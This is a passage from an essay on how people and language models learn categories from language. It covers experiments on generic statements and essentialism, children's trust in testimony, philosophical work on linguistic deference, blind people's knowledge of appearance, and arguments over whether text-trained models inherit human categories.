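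The paper compares learning a category's coherence with learning the bias of a coin, where each generic counts as one toss that came up heads. In the simplest version of the model, a learner who starts with no idea how coherent the category is and hears 16 generics should give the next property a 17/18 probability, or about 0.94, of going with the kind. Suppose none of those generics mentioned hands or paint, and she then sees a Zarpie painting his hands yellow. Assume that 80% of Zarpies would do this if it went with the kind, and 10% if it didn't. She should estimate that about 76% of Zarpies paint their hands yellow, compared with 45% if she hadn't heard the generics.

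Specific statements should have the opposite effect. Taken literally, "This Zarpie eats flowers" is only about one person. But a listener who considers the alternatives will notice that the speaker chose not to say "Zarpies eat flowers", and will conclude that eating flowers is probably this Zarpie's own habit. After 16 such sentences, being a Zarpie will seem to matter little.

Zhang and colleagues tested both predictions with 284 adults. One group heard 16 generics about Zarpies, another heard 16 specific statements, and a third heard nothing. All three groups then estimated how common 16 new behaviours were among Zarpies. Compared with the group that heard nothing, the generics group gave higher estimates (p = 0.01) and the specific-statements group gave lower ones (p < 0.001).

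The second result has another possible explanation. The group that heard nothing also saw no pictures, whereas the others saw 16 Zarpies with 16 different oddities, which could by itself suggest that Zarpies have little in common. The comparison between generic and specific wording doesn't have this problem, since both groups saw the same pictures. But the generic book was titled *All About Zarpies* and the specific one *Look at this Zarpie!*, and this difference could have affected the results. The authors say they have since found graded effects of wording in ongoing work without the covers.

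Rhodes and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the kind from its properties even more clearly. Children heard two people disagree. In one version, the first speaker said "Zarpies have striped hair" and the second said "No they don't!" In the other, the second speaker replied "No, this Zarpie has striped hair." Children formed more essentialist beliefs in the first version, even though the speakers had not agreed on any fact about Zarpies. Apparently it was enough that both speakers had talked about Zarpies as a kind.

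If a speaker's choice of words is evidence of what he thinks, it should matter whether he knows the subject. Children who hear that Zarpies are good at painting conclude that another group, the Gorps, are not, but only if they expect the speaker to know about both groups. In *Speaker knowledge modulates the effects of generic language on essentialist beliefs*, Stephenson, Moran and colleagues tested whether the speaker's knowledge also affects essentialism, with 448 children aged five to nine and 433 adults. The narrator said either that he had lived in the Zarpies' town for a long time or that he had never been there.

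In the first of the two studies, participants heard eight statements and then answered the questions. When the narrator was knowledgeable, adults' odds of giving an essentialist answer were 2.2 times as high after generics as after specific statements, but the wording had no such effect on adults when he was ignorant. Children's odds were 1.2 times as high after generics whatever the narrator knew, even though they had correctly answered about 95% of the questions about what he would know.

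In the second study, the questions came right after each statement. Generics from a knowledgeable speaker now made children's odds about 3.15 times as high, and generics from an ignorant speaker had no significant effect. Perhaps children in the first study remembered the generics but forgot who had said them. But Stephenson and colleagues also made the speaker visible in the second study and had the ignorant speaker misidentify the town library, so memory may not be the whole explanation. If it is a large part, children in ordinary life may also come to believe generics from ignorant speakers once they forget the source.

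### Does a generic convey a hidden cause?

Essentialism includes at least two beliefs. The first is that the category is a real kind, whose members have much in common beneath the surface. The second is that something inside the members, such as blood or genes, makes them what they are. The evidence so far is strongest on the first belief, and several of the standard questions measure little of the second. For instance, someone can estimate that most Zarpies buzz when they are angry without having any view of why they do.

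Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil reported in 2019 that adults who heard generics about a new group's biological properties thought of the group as natural, while those who heard generics about its cultural properties thought of it as socially constructed. Adults may have learned to override an essentialist habit that children still have, so Noyes and Keil tested 240 children aged four to nine with a made-up group called Vawnsies in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (2020).

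Half the children heard biological generics, such as "Vawnsies feel sick when they drink milk", and half heard cultural ones, such as "Vawnsies believe that fish talk to God". The researchers then tested whether the children saw Vawnsies as a kind by showing them an individual with a trait such as freckles on his feet and asking, "Is that because he's a Vawnsie?" They tested separately whether the children thought the cause of the Vawnsie properties was inborn, by describing a Vawnsie baby who grew up with an American woman and asking whether that baby would have them.

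Children who heard about a property in generic wording said yes to the question about kind 87% of the time, and those answers were far less common after specific wording. The rate was high for both biological properties (91%) and cultural ones (84%). However, children expected the baby to have the biological properties 65% of the time and the cultural ones only 27% of the time.

An early essentialist habit should show most clearly in the four- and five-year-olds. They did not distinguish between biological and cultural properties, and they expected the baby to have the Vawnsie properties only 38% of the time, which is below chance. If anything, they assumed that Vawnsies learn to be the way they are rather than being born that way.

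Rhodes and colleagues reply that essentialism has several components, so a result on one of them can't show that generics don't promote essentialism. This is fair, but the component in dispute, an inner cause, is the one that gives essentialism its name. An experiment that used generics with explicit causes gives them better support. Some children heard that "Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint stripes in their hair", and others heard the same explanation about one Zarpie. The children who heard the generics later saw the Zarpies' properties as more innate than the other children did, even though the sentences gave an external cause.

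The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the argument suggests. The Zarpie experiments compare generic with specific wording and find that generics raise belief in an inborn cause. Every child in the Vawnsie experiment heard generics, so the percentages show how children answered after hearing them, but not how much the generics changed their answers. If only 20% of the youngest children's answers would have favoured inheritance after specific wording, generics would have nearly doubled that figure and still left upbringing as the usual answer. The actual figure is unknown because the experiment had no group that heard only specific wording.

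A generic, then, reliably conveys that there is a kind worth generalising over. It may also nudge people towards assuming an inborn cause, but they infer the cause largely from what they already know and from the property itself. Rhodes and colleagues allow that generics may promote belief in a real kind more consistently than belief in an inner essence.

Rhodes and colleagues expect the way adults talk to have the most influence on how children think about groups of people, because a child has some reason to suspect that a group marks a deep difference and some reason to doubt it. Children expect animals to have a hidden nature even without hearing generics about them, so "birds fly" adds little to that expectation. Nobody expects hammers to have a hidden nature, and Rhodes and colleagues predict that generics about hammers won't change this.

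## How much can people learn about a category by being told?

Children have little reason to doubt what they are told about Zarpies, because they know nothing else about them. In ordinary life, people also tell children things that clash with what the children can see. Adults say that a whale is a mammal, though it looks like a fish, and that the ground is part of a sphere, though it looks flat. Children who believed only what fitted appearances could never use testimony to correct a category they had formed by looking, but children who believed everything could be misled about a category by one careless speaker.

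### When a speaker contradicts appearances

Even toddlers resist some claims about what an object is. *More than Meets the Eye* (Lane, Harris and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that toddlers stare at the speaker or the object when they hear someone call a cup a shoe. By the age of two, most children protest when an adult calls a car a ball.

The psychologist Vikram Jaswal gave children claims that were easier to believe, such as that a mostly cat-like animal with a few dog-like features was a dog. In *Looks Aren't Everything* (2007), he and Ellen Markman showed 56 two-year-olds animals and artefacts that looked like members of one familiar category and called them by the name of another. The children were receptive to these names and drew inferences from them. For instance, a child who accepts that a cat-like animal is a dog should expect it to want a bone rather than milk.

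An experiment with 40 other two-year-olds counts against the possibility that children of that age couldn't tell what they were looking at. Those with larger vocabularies were better at recognising unusual members of familiar categories, and they were also the most willing to accept a surprising name.

Four-year-olds are harder to persuade. HealthDay's *Preschoolers Are Hip to Adult Errors* (2005) reports figures from a conference talk by Jaswal. In the experiment, an adult took something that looked like a key out of a box and called it a spoon. Four-year-olds accepted such names about 40% of the time, and many of them corrected the adult. When the adult first said "you're not going to believe this", they accepted the names about 87% of the time. Jaswal had published a similar result in 2004 with hybrids like the cat-dog. Children can presumably infer from the warning that the speaker has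 noticed how the thing looks, so the odd name isn't a slip of the tongue. Lane and colleagues point out that children may also be more impressed by a longer statement.

Ronfard, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of counter-perceptual testimony on children's categorization after a delay*, measured how long such a correction lasts. They showed eight hybrids to 71 children aged three to five. Each hybrid had three-quarters of its features from one animal or object and a quarter from another. The children first chose between the two names, and about two-thirds of the time they chose the one that fitted most of the features. A woman in a video then gave the name the child had not chosen. The children next answered a question such as whether the animal barks or meows. Their answers matched the woman's name 77% of the time when it fitted most of the features and 67% of the time when it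 didn't, a borderline difference.

These rates are well above Jaswal's 40%. The experimenter had openly asked the woman for her opinion after the child gave an answer, so her reply was less likely to be a slip of the tongue. It made no difference whether the experimenter had introduced her as a teacher or a mother.

The experimenter returned 4 to 44 days later and asked for the names again. Children who had accepted the woman's name tended to keep it, however long the gap, if it fitted most of the features. Otherwise, its influence faded. The researchers estimate that after a week, children used the woman's name 75% of the time if they had accepted it at first and 27% if they had rejected it. After five weeks, the figures were 38% and 19%.

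In this comparison, the children who believed the woman may have been less sure of their own answers to begin with, and every group heard a second opinion, so we can't tell how often children would have changed their minds without one. But Ronfard and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which children passed a surprising name on to another adult who hadn't heard it. The children probably wouldn't have done that if they had agreed only to be polite.

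Lane and colleagues showed unambiguous, ordinary objects, such as a rock, to 95 children aged three to six. An adult in a video claimed that the rock was soap. Half the children heard that it looked like a rock but "really and truly" was soap. The others heard only that it was soap, with a sentence or two about what soap does. The researchers also used trick objects, such as real soap shaped like a rock, to test whether the children understood that a thing can differ from how it looks.

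Children with a weak grasp of that idea accepted fewer than half of the claims, while those with perfect scores on the trick objects accepted about half, so accepting an odd claim isn't always a sign of naivety. Mentioning the misleading appearance also made children more willing to believe. The older children were readier to call the rock soap than to agree that someone could wash with it, so a child who adopts a name may not accept everything it implies.

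Children rarely accept a claim that contradicts what they can plainly see. Corriveau and Harris (2010) describe an experiment in which a speaker contradicted children about a colour they had seen. Only 11% of three-year-olds and 22% of four-year-olds agreed with a speaker who had been reliable before, and almost none agreed with a speaker who had been unreliable.

Adults may defer to names more than children do. *To children (but not adults) a rose by any other name*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment with two invented creatures, a "flurp" with a pink head that moved up and down and a "jalet" with a blue head that moved sideways. When a creature had the head of one and the name of the other, most adults went by the name. For preschoolers, the moving head could outweigh the name, as the account of names as features would predict.

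A calculation with invented numbers shows how a sensible learner could accept some surprising names and reject others. Suppose that, going by its looks, a child gives the cat-like animal a 10% chance of being a dog, and gives the rock a 1% chance of being soap. Suppose also that a speaker gives the wrong name 5% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the animal is a dog, once the speaker has called it one:

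(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.68

The table repeats this for the rock and for speakers who make mistakes less or more often.

| Claim | Chance before anyone speaks | Speaker wrong 5% of the time | Speaker wrong 1% of the time | Speaker wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat-like animal is a dog | 10% | 68% | 92% | 10% |
| The rock is soap | 1% | 16% | 50% | 1% |

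A speaker who says "you're not going to believe this" is less likely to be making a slip, so the 1% column applies instead of the 5% column. A child learns nothing from a speaker who is wrong half the time. The experimental results roughly fit this pattern, though nobody has shown that children do anything like this arithmetic. To behave as if they did, they would need some idea of how often a speaker is wrong.

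### Choosing whom to believe

By the age of four, children keep track of which speakers have been accurate. Koenig and Harris (2005) tested this in three experiments with 119 preschoolers, reported in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*. Harvard Gazette's *Monsters, tooth fairies, God, and germs!* (2004) describes the method. One speaker correctly names a shoe, a cup and a spoon, and another gets them wrong. Then one speaker calls an obscure gadget from a hardware store a "modi", and the other calls it a "toma". Most children choose the name given by the speaker who named the familiar objects correctly.

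In the first of the three experiments, four-year-olds preferred the accurate speaker and could predict who would be right in future, but three-year-olds could not. Children of both ages trusted a speaker who knew the names of things over one who didn't. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), by Pasquini, Corriveau, Koenig and Harris, helps explain the age difference. Three-year-olds chose the more accurate of two speakers only if one had made no mistakes, whereas four-year-olds compared how often each had been wrong. A child who mistrusts anyone after a single error will trust a speaker who is wrong one time in four no more than one who is wrong three times in four.

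Hume thought people come to trust testimony because they have often found that it matches what they observe. The "modi" experiment fits this view. It also shows how a child can extend trust to something she can't check, such as the name of the gadget, by judging the speaker on whether he named shoes and spoons correctly.

Children can't check much of what adults tell them in this way. In 2006 Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig reviewed what children believe about the shape of the earth, the brain, the organs inside the body, God, and the afterlife. Harris (2022) writes in *From Charitable Inference to Active Credence* that by seven or eight, children accept that the earth is a sphere and that thinking depends on the brain. They have presumably learned both from other people. The Harvard Gazette reports that children of four and five readily say that germs exist and just as readily admit that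 they don't know what germs look like.

*Imagination and Testimony in the Child's Construction of Reality* (Harris, Abarbanell and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments in which children were sure that invisible scientific things such as germs and oxygen exist, and somewhat less sure about special beings such as Santa Claus and God. The children had seen none of these, so the difference must come from something other than direct observation.

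Harris suggests that it comes from how people talk. Adults mention germs in passing, when talking about dirty hands or stomach aches, without declaring that they believe in them. McLoughlin, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs about unobservable scientific and religious entities*, recorded 25 American parents talking with their children, who were mostly between five and seven, about germs, oxygen, electricity, God, heaven and angels. Parents expressed more doubt about the religious subjects and more often mentioned that people disagree about them. They also more often said outright whether the thing was real, which a speaker has little reason to do if everyone takes it for granted. The more religious the parents were, the less they hedged. These patterns were associated with what the children believed.

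The study had 25 families and didn't control what anyone said, so it can't show that the wording caused the beliefs. A parent who speaks of God without hedging may also take the child to church. Germs and angels differ in other ways too, since a child can see that people who share a cup with someone ill often fall ill. But the children must have got the category of germs from adults. They have a word, a few generics (germs make you ill, soap kills them) and confidence that the word applies to something, but they couldn't tell a germ from other specks under a microscope.

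### Words whose boundaries other people draw

Adults are often in the same position. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His idea of both was a big deciduous tree. Yet "elm" as he used it applied to elms and not to beeches. If he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong even though the tree fit his idea of an elm, so the word meant more than "a tree that fits my idea of an elm".

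Putnam concluded that what a person's word applies to depends on other people and on the things themselves, as well as on what is in that person's head. He called the dependence on other people the division of linguistic labour. Many people buy and wear gold, but only a few need to know how to test whether a metal is gold, and the rest can rely on them. Through this deference, the rest use "gold" to mean whatever the experts' tests are meant to detect.

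Putnam thought that speakers who defer to experts must still know some minimum about a word before their community counts them as having learned it. For example, English speakers have to know that tigers are typically striped, but they don't have to know how an elm's leaves differ from a beech's.

Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to beliefs in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and knows that it is in his wrists and fingers, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that his kind of arthritis is better to have than liver cancer. The man feels a pain in his thigh and worries that his arthritis has spread. His doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

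Burge then changes only the community. Suppose the same man, with the same body and history of sensations, lives among people who use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including some that affect the thigh. When he says the same words to his doctor, he is right, but he isn't talking about arthritis, since his word covers a different set of ailments. So two people can be internally alike and still have different beliefs because the people around them use a word differently.

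The main objection is that Burge's patient doesn't fully understand the word. A critic may say that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh lacks the category of arthritis and is applying the word to a looser category of his own, something like "painful condition of the joints or limbs". On this view, the doctor corrects a mistake about a word, and nothing about the man's thoughts depends on other people.

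Burge replies that this doesn't fit how the man behaves. If he had a looser category in mind, his belief about his thigh would have been true, and he could keep it and say he had only chosen the wrong word. Instead, he takes the doctor to have told him something about the disease he was worried about. His other beliefs, such as that he has had arthritis in his wrists for years, also seem to be about the disease the doctor means.

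Burge adds that incomplete understanding is normal. People sign contracts without knowing exactly what counts as one, and order brisket without knowing which cuts qualify. If everyone who partly understood a word had a private category for it, people would seldom share categories. Burge accepts that there is a limit, since nobody would conclude that a man who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink believes he has been drinking orangutans.

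The reply makes a good case that the patient's word refers to arthritis, but the critic is still partly right. To predict that the man will rub his arthritis cream on his thigh, we have to know how he understands the disease, and knowing what the doctor means by the word doesn't help. Distinguishing between a category and a concept accounts for both points. The patient shares the category with his doctor because he uses the word for the same set of conditions and accepts correction about it. The concept he uses to sort and reason is less detailed than hers and partly wrong.

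A person can therefore have a category but rely on others to tell what belongs to it. Putnam, for example, would fail if someone asked him to sort elm leaves from beech leaves. Whether a language model's words refer to things in the same way is a separate question, because deferring to other speakers involves intending to use a word as they do.

### People born blind

Putnam could have learned to recognise elms in an afternoon, but someone born blind can never see much of what other people talk about. Philosophers have long used blindness to ask how much people can learn from language without the experience it describes. John Locke told of a studious blind man who claimed to have finally understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought no description could give such a man the idea of a colour.

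The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied this question in children in *Language and Experience* (1985). Much of the book concerns Kelli, a girl who had been blind virtually from birth. By about three, she used "look" and "see" meaningfully, and for her own actions "look" meant exploring with her hands. Blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back when the researchers told them to look up, but Kelli kept her head still and reached upward. If someone told her that she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it. When they then said that she could look, she ran her hands all over it.

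Kelli also knew that the word meant something else for other people. She understood that they could see things from a distance, but not through a barrier. By about five she knew that physical things have colours and ideas don't, and that she needed a sighted person to tell her what colour a thing was.

Kelli's mother couldn't have taught her all this just by saying "look" at the right moments, because the same things were often nearby when she used other verbs. Landau and Gleitman argued that Kelli got some of the meaning from grammar. English speakers say "see whether it's raining" but not "touch whether it's raining." A child who notices that "see" can be followed by a whole clause has a hint that the verb concerns finding something out.

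Kelli's case is detailed, but it covers only one child. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults born blind with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35. Animals are useful for testing what people learn by being told, because few people have touched animals such as hippopotamuses. Participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, picked the odd one out by shape, and chose which texture an animal had.

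Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though imperfectly, about what animals look like, except for their colour. Sighted people also described each animal's shape, texture and colour, and colour was the easiest to put into words. If blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best.

Kim, Bedny and two colleagues looked at colour more closely in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations: a banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, a stop sign's colour helps people recognise it, and people buy cars in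 whatever colour they like. Both groups extended this reasoning to invented objects.

Locke expected nearly the opposite. He allowed that a blind person might learn isolated facts about colours, but denied that such a person could understand them. The blind participants knew fewer of the facts than sighted people but shared their understanding. They may still lack the experience of scarlet, which Locke's blind man was seeking, and none of these tasks could detect that. Of the four levels, they did well on structure and causal knowledge, and worst on facts that a sighted person can see at a glance.

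### Descriptions, word statistics or inference

The results on animals started an argument about how blind people learn what animals look like. Kim, Elli and Bedny proposed that they infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal and that it flies can infer that it has fur like a mammal and is shaped like a bird. The disagreements between blind and sighted people fitted this idea, because blind people's answers tended to follow animals' broad groups and habitats. Inference works less well for colour, because someone who knows that an animal is a mammal can infer that it probably has fur, but not much about whether the fur is brown or grey.

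Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019) that the patterns of ordinary language might be enough to teach blind people what animals look like. Words for similar things tend to occur near similar words. "Shark" and "dolphin" both appear near "fin", "swim" and "sea", even if no one writes that the two animals have the same shape. A program can use these patterns to measure how similar two words are. Lewis and her co-authors found that such measures predicted how blind and sighted people judged the animals' appearance. A blind person might therefore have absorbed this knowledge from thousands of sentences, few of which described appearance.

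In the same year Markus Ostarek, Jeroen van Paridon and Guillermo Montero-Melis made a different criticism in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. People may find colours easy to put into words when a researcher asks, but that doesn't mean they mention them otherwise. English speakers have more occasion to say "black sheep" than "white sheep", because most sheep are white and everyone knows it. A learner who counted words could easily get the colour of sheep wrong. This weakens the original argument against learning from descriptions. Blind people may know little about animals' colours because nobody tells them, and they may still remember what people do tell them about shape and texture.

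It is also a problem for learning from word patterns alone, at least for colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny replied to both letters, arguing that language is a useful source of knowledge about appearance but that counts of which words occur together are not. They also argued that any learner, human or computer, has to make inferences from what it hears.

The similarity measures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because we would expect them to correlate with people's answers either way. The patterns that put "shark" near "tuna" reflect that both are fish and live in the sea, and a blind person would make inferences from those same facts. Testing people on animals they have never heard of would help. If an experimenter says only that a "wug" is a bird that lives in the Arctic and swims, a person who expects it to have feathers must have inferred this from the description, because the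 word "wug" has no history in the language.

The 2021 experiments take a step in this direction by using invented objects, and their results favour inference. Word patterns may still play a part, because the descriptions used familiar words, and people may have learned what to expect of a gem or a coin partly from how others talk about them. Blind people most likely do both. They learn from conversation what kinds of things there are, sometimes without anyone setting out to tell them, and then reason from the kind to the particular case.

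### What blind people have that a text learner lacks

People born blind are the closest human comparison for a model trained on text, because on some subjects both depend on what others have said. *Constructing meaning from language*, a review by Wang, Akshi and colleagues, compares what people born blind and large language models know about visual appearance. Lupyan and colleagues recommend the review for its parallels between blind people and models on which aspects of the visual world a learner could in principle get from language.

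The comparison has limits, because blind people lack one sense and a text-only learner lacks all of them. A blind child can stroke a cat, feel where its legs join its body and hear it move. When somebody tells her that a lion is like a huge cat with long hair around its head, she can form an idea of a lion because she already knows cats, size and hair by touch. Kelli's understanding of "look" also began with what she could do with her hands.

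A blind person can also ask questions. Kelli knew that sighted people could tell her what colour a thing was. A child who wonders whether whales have fur can ask an adult, and ask again if the answer puzzles her. She can also choose whom to ask, and by age four she probably has some idea of who tends to be right. During pretraining, a language model gets whichever passage comes next and can't ask the writer about it.

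Lupyan and colleagues note that language models receive vastly more language than any person does, so a model may come across facts about lions that no one ever mentions to a blind child. The experiments with blind adults show that people can learn a good deal about how things look without seeing them. But those adults had also touched things, heard them and asked about them, so the experiments can't show that language alone would have been enough.

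## Why would a learner trained only on text end up with human categories?

Some researchers still expect a model trained only on text to end up with the categories of the people who wrote it. They present their reasons in different ways, but the argument has roughly five steps:

1. People choose words according to their categories. A gardener writes "seedling" or "weed" depending on how she has sorted the plant.
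2. Her text therefore carries traces of her categories, even where she doesn't name them. She waters some plants and pulls up others.
3. A learner that works out her categories will predict her words better than one that doesn't.
4. A powerful enough learner with enough text will work them out.
5. A model trained to predict text therefore acquires human categories, whatever groupings it would have found by itself.

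Maize looks the same whether it is a crop or a weed, but farmers write about the two differently, so distinguishing them helps a learner predict what farmers write.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning concepts from text with physics. People could build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Likewise, a learner might work backwards from text to human concepts because those concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill also point to a mathematical result showing that it is sometimes possible to reconstruct the shape of a system that changes over time from a record of only one of its many dimensions. They use this result to argue that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from text, and don't claim that it proves anything about language.

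### What a category saves

A small invented example shows why having the right categories would help a learner predict text. Suppose a text consists of short passages, each about an animal with a new name. The animals belong to two equally common kinds, but no sentence mentions the kinds. Writers say that an animal of one kind "lays eggs" or "has feathers", and that an animal of the other kind "has fur" or "nurses its young". For each sentence, they pick one of the two predicates for that animal's kind at random, and they may pick the same one again.

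A learner's prediction error is usually measured in bits. If the learner gave the actual next word or phrase a probability of p, the error is log₂(1/p) bits. Pretraining adjusts a language model to make the average error as low as possible.

A passage begins, "The dax lays eggs. The dax …" A learner that has the two kinds can tell which one the dax belongs to, so it gives "lays eggs" and "has feathers" a probability of 1/2 each. Its loss on the next predicate is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A learner without the kinds knows only that all four predicates are equally common in the text, so it gives each of them 1/4 and its loss is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

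Both learners need 2 bits for the opening sentence, since neither can yet predict what kind of animal a dax is. Over a passage of ten sentences, the learner with the two kinds needs 2 + 9 = 11 bits and the other needs 20. Training favours changes that reduce the number of bits, so it favours forming the two kinds.

A learner could also have formed these kinds by looking at the animals, so the kinds are not especially human. But suppose that all the passages are about rabbits. Some rabbits "sleep in a hutch" or "visit the vet", and others "ruin the lettuces" or "set off the trap". A learner that sorted rabbits by anatomy would put them all together and need 2 bits to encode each sentence. To reduce that to 1 bit, it has to distinguish pets from pests, which differ in how people treat them.

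### Three versions of the argument

Lupyan and colleagues emphasize vocabulary most. They regard words as inventions that many people produced together over a long time, rather than as reflections of divisions already present in nature. Very few people could invent number words, for example, though almost any child can learn them. People who learn a language acquire thousands of such abstractions ready-made. A model that learns to predict text recovers the structure behind the text, which Lupyan and colleagues describe as "the world through human eyes".

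The three authors also propose training some networks on language and others only on data without language, then comparing them on tasks that don't involve words. They expect the networks without language to manage the sort of intelligence that animals have, but to struggle with analogies and with understanding other people's minds. They have no experiment to support this prediction.

The philosopher Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, is mainly interested in reasoning, and he discusses inherited categories to help explain it. He claims that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language, and he attributes this to how much language leaves out. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million. The video also shows details such as the thief's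 jacket and the weather. A system that learns from video must first discover which details matter, whereas language models receive what Rothschild calls "pre-made" abstractions because writers have already chosen what to include.

Levine (2025), in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, suggests that language models observe human minds through text and copy what they do. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". If he is right, a simple learning procedure that produces human-like abilities may not be evidence that the mind learns in a similar way. The copy is crude, and the model skips the work that people did to form their representations of the world.

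In Plato's story, prisoners in a cave see only shadows on a wall and take them for the world. *The cave allegory revisited* places GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, in a deeper cave, where it can't see even the shadows. Its only input is the prisoners' talk, and it is trained to predict the next syllable, so any categories it picks up will come from the prisoners.

These versions differ on how much people's own categories depend on language. Lupyan and colleagues think people, like models, get many of their abstractions from a vocabulary that others built up. Rothschild thinks people learn many abstractions without language, including objects, agents and causes, because infants and animals can reason about these too. If so, a model trained on text would get some categories from language that the people who wrote the text didn't need language to learn. Levine's alternative implies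 that a model could have human categories without being very good at forming new ones from experience.

Rothschild and Levine both rely on the fact that models trained to predict video had not matched language models, but they explain it differently. Video may be hard because it contains too much detail, or because nobody has sorted it beforehand. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a compact record that nobody has sorted. Language doesn't qualify because people made it, and it is the only compact code they have that suits nearly every subject. Chess notation and number systems are also compact, but each covers only one subject.

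The evidence about video is also getting old. Rothschild wrote the chapter in the summer of 2024, and in May 2026 he added a note saying that newer systems, including some that learn from video, would need discussion. He doesn't think they change the basic argument. He says it would be refuted, for example, if a system trained without any language continued videos in a way that showed a good grasp of causes, agents and numbers. That would damage his claim about reasoning, but a text-trained model could still have inherited its categories.

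### What writers leave out

People generally choose words by their categories, but they don't all have the same categories. A model that predicts text by both gardeners and botanists has to learn two different categories called "lily" and infer which one a given writer is using. It therefore ends up with a large collection of overlapping human categories, some of which contradict each other.

Text may not carry enough traces of human categories for a learner to acquire them. People seldom write what they expect their readers to know, such as that most sheep are white. Many human categories also have no common name. A person can recognise a friend by his walk, or see that a chair is about to tip over, without ever putting either into words. If a category doesn't affect what anybody writes, a learner can't discover it by predicting text, however accurate its predictions are.

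What people say can reflect facts that nobody states. In August 2024, Rothschild asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. The model answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off the edge. Probably nobody had ever written about this situation, so the model must have put the answer together from what people write about slopes, tables and round things.

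Rothschild calls the answer cogent, but it overlooks that people often stand a toilet roll on one of its flat ends, in which case it would stay where it was. Nobody needs to tell a reader that a roll can stand up. Rothschild offers this single example as an illustration, not as evidence, but it suggests that text should best transmit the categories that people argue about, give advice on and explain to one another, and should do worst with what everyone has known since early childhood.

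### Could a learner predict well without the categories?

A learner can predict a fair amount of text from shallow cues. Rothschild imagines a program that writes fluent sentences on roughly the right topic without understanding anything. When someone asks why different US states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. This program would predict text much better than chance, because sentences about birds tend to follow questions about birds.

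The invented animals show the same problem. A learner could keep a table of which predicate follows which, so that after "lays eggs" it predicts "lays eggs" or "has feathers". It then needs 1 bit to encode the second sentence about the dax, the same as the learner with the two kinds, but it does so without representing kinds.

The table works less well when the text is a little more realistic. Suppose writers also say that animals of both kinds "sleep at night", and choose equally among the three predicates that suit each kind. A passage begins, "The dax lays eggs. The dax sleeps at night. The dax …" The learner with the kinds can still identify the dax as an egg-layer. It gives each of the three suitable predicates a probability of 1/3, so its loss on the next predicate is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

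The table uses only the latest sentence, which fits both kinds equally well. It gives "sleeps at night" a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four predicates 1/6. Its average cost is therefore

(1/3 × log₂ 3) + (2/3 × log₂ 6) ≈ 2.25 bits.

A table that looked back two sentences would fix this, but it would fail if another uninformative sentence came in between. Such tables also grow quickly: with 40 predicates, a table of which one follows which would need 40 × 40 = 1,600 entries, and one that looked back two sentences would need 64,000. The learner with the kinds needs little more than a list of the 40 predicates and the kinds each one suits. It can also handle two predicates that have never appeared together in the text, for which the table would have no data.

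A learner is most likely to form a category when its memory is limited, the text is varied and the category often helps it predict the text. Training only weakly favors a distinction that saves one bit in every million words. There is much stronger reason to expect a learner to acquire "dog" and "promise" than a category that appears in a few specialist manuals.

Piantadosi and Hill use AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a network that learned about something missing from its data. Some proteins fold around a zinc ion. AlphaFold has never been given a zinc ion, but it often puts the surrounding parts of these proteins in the right places, leaving room for the ion. The ion affects the protein's shape, much as a writer's categories affect her text. Recovering categories from text may well be harder, though, because writers disagree, change their minds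 and make jokes, while zinc behaves the same way in every protein.

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) doubts that learning predictive patterns leads to human-like thought. He argues that thinking comes before language: brains start out with the capacity to model the world, and children's language builds on it. A mouse has no language and a brain about a thousand times smaller than a human's, yet it can work out how to move objects and reach its goals in new situations. He expects a system that starts with only a mechanism for learning patterns to be brittle, and he thinks language models are. He reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a contest for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States but less than 75% on one for third- and fourth-graders.

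Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2, and one pair of test scores is weak evidence about a model's categories, because a model could have the category "triangle" and still make mistakes when reasoning about triangles. The example is more useful as a warning against inferring a general grasp of a subject from success on its hardest problems.

Tenenbaum also relies on a distinction between knowing the rules of a language and being able to think with it, and on evidence that the brain handles the two separately. Lupyan and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may be separate, in models as well as in people, but deny that this makes the thinking independent of language. A model probably uses different circuits to make a verb agree with its noun and to diagnose a patient, but it learned both from text. If Lupyan and colleagues are right, the disagreement is about where an ability comes from, and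 mapping the finished brain or network can't settle that.

### Having a category, or knowing that people have it

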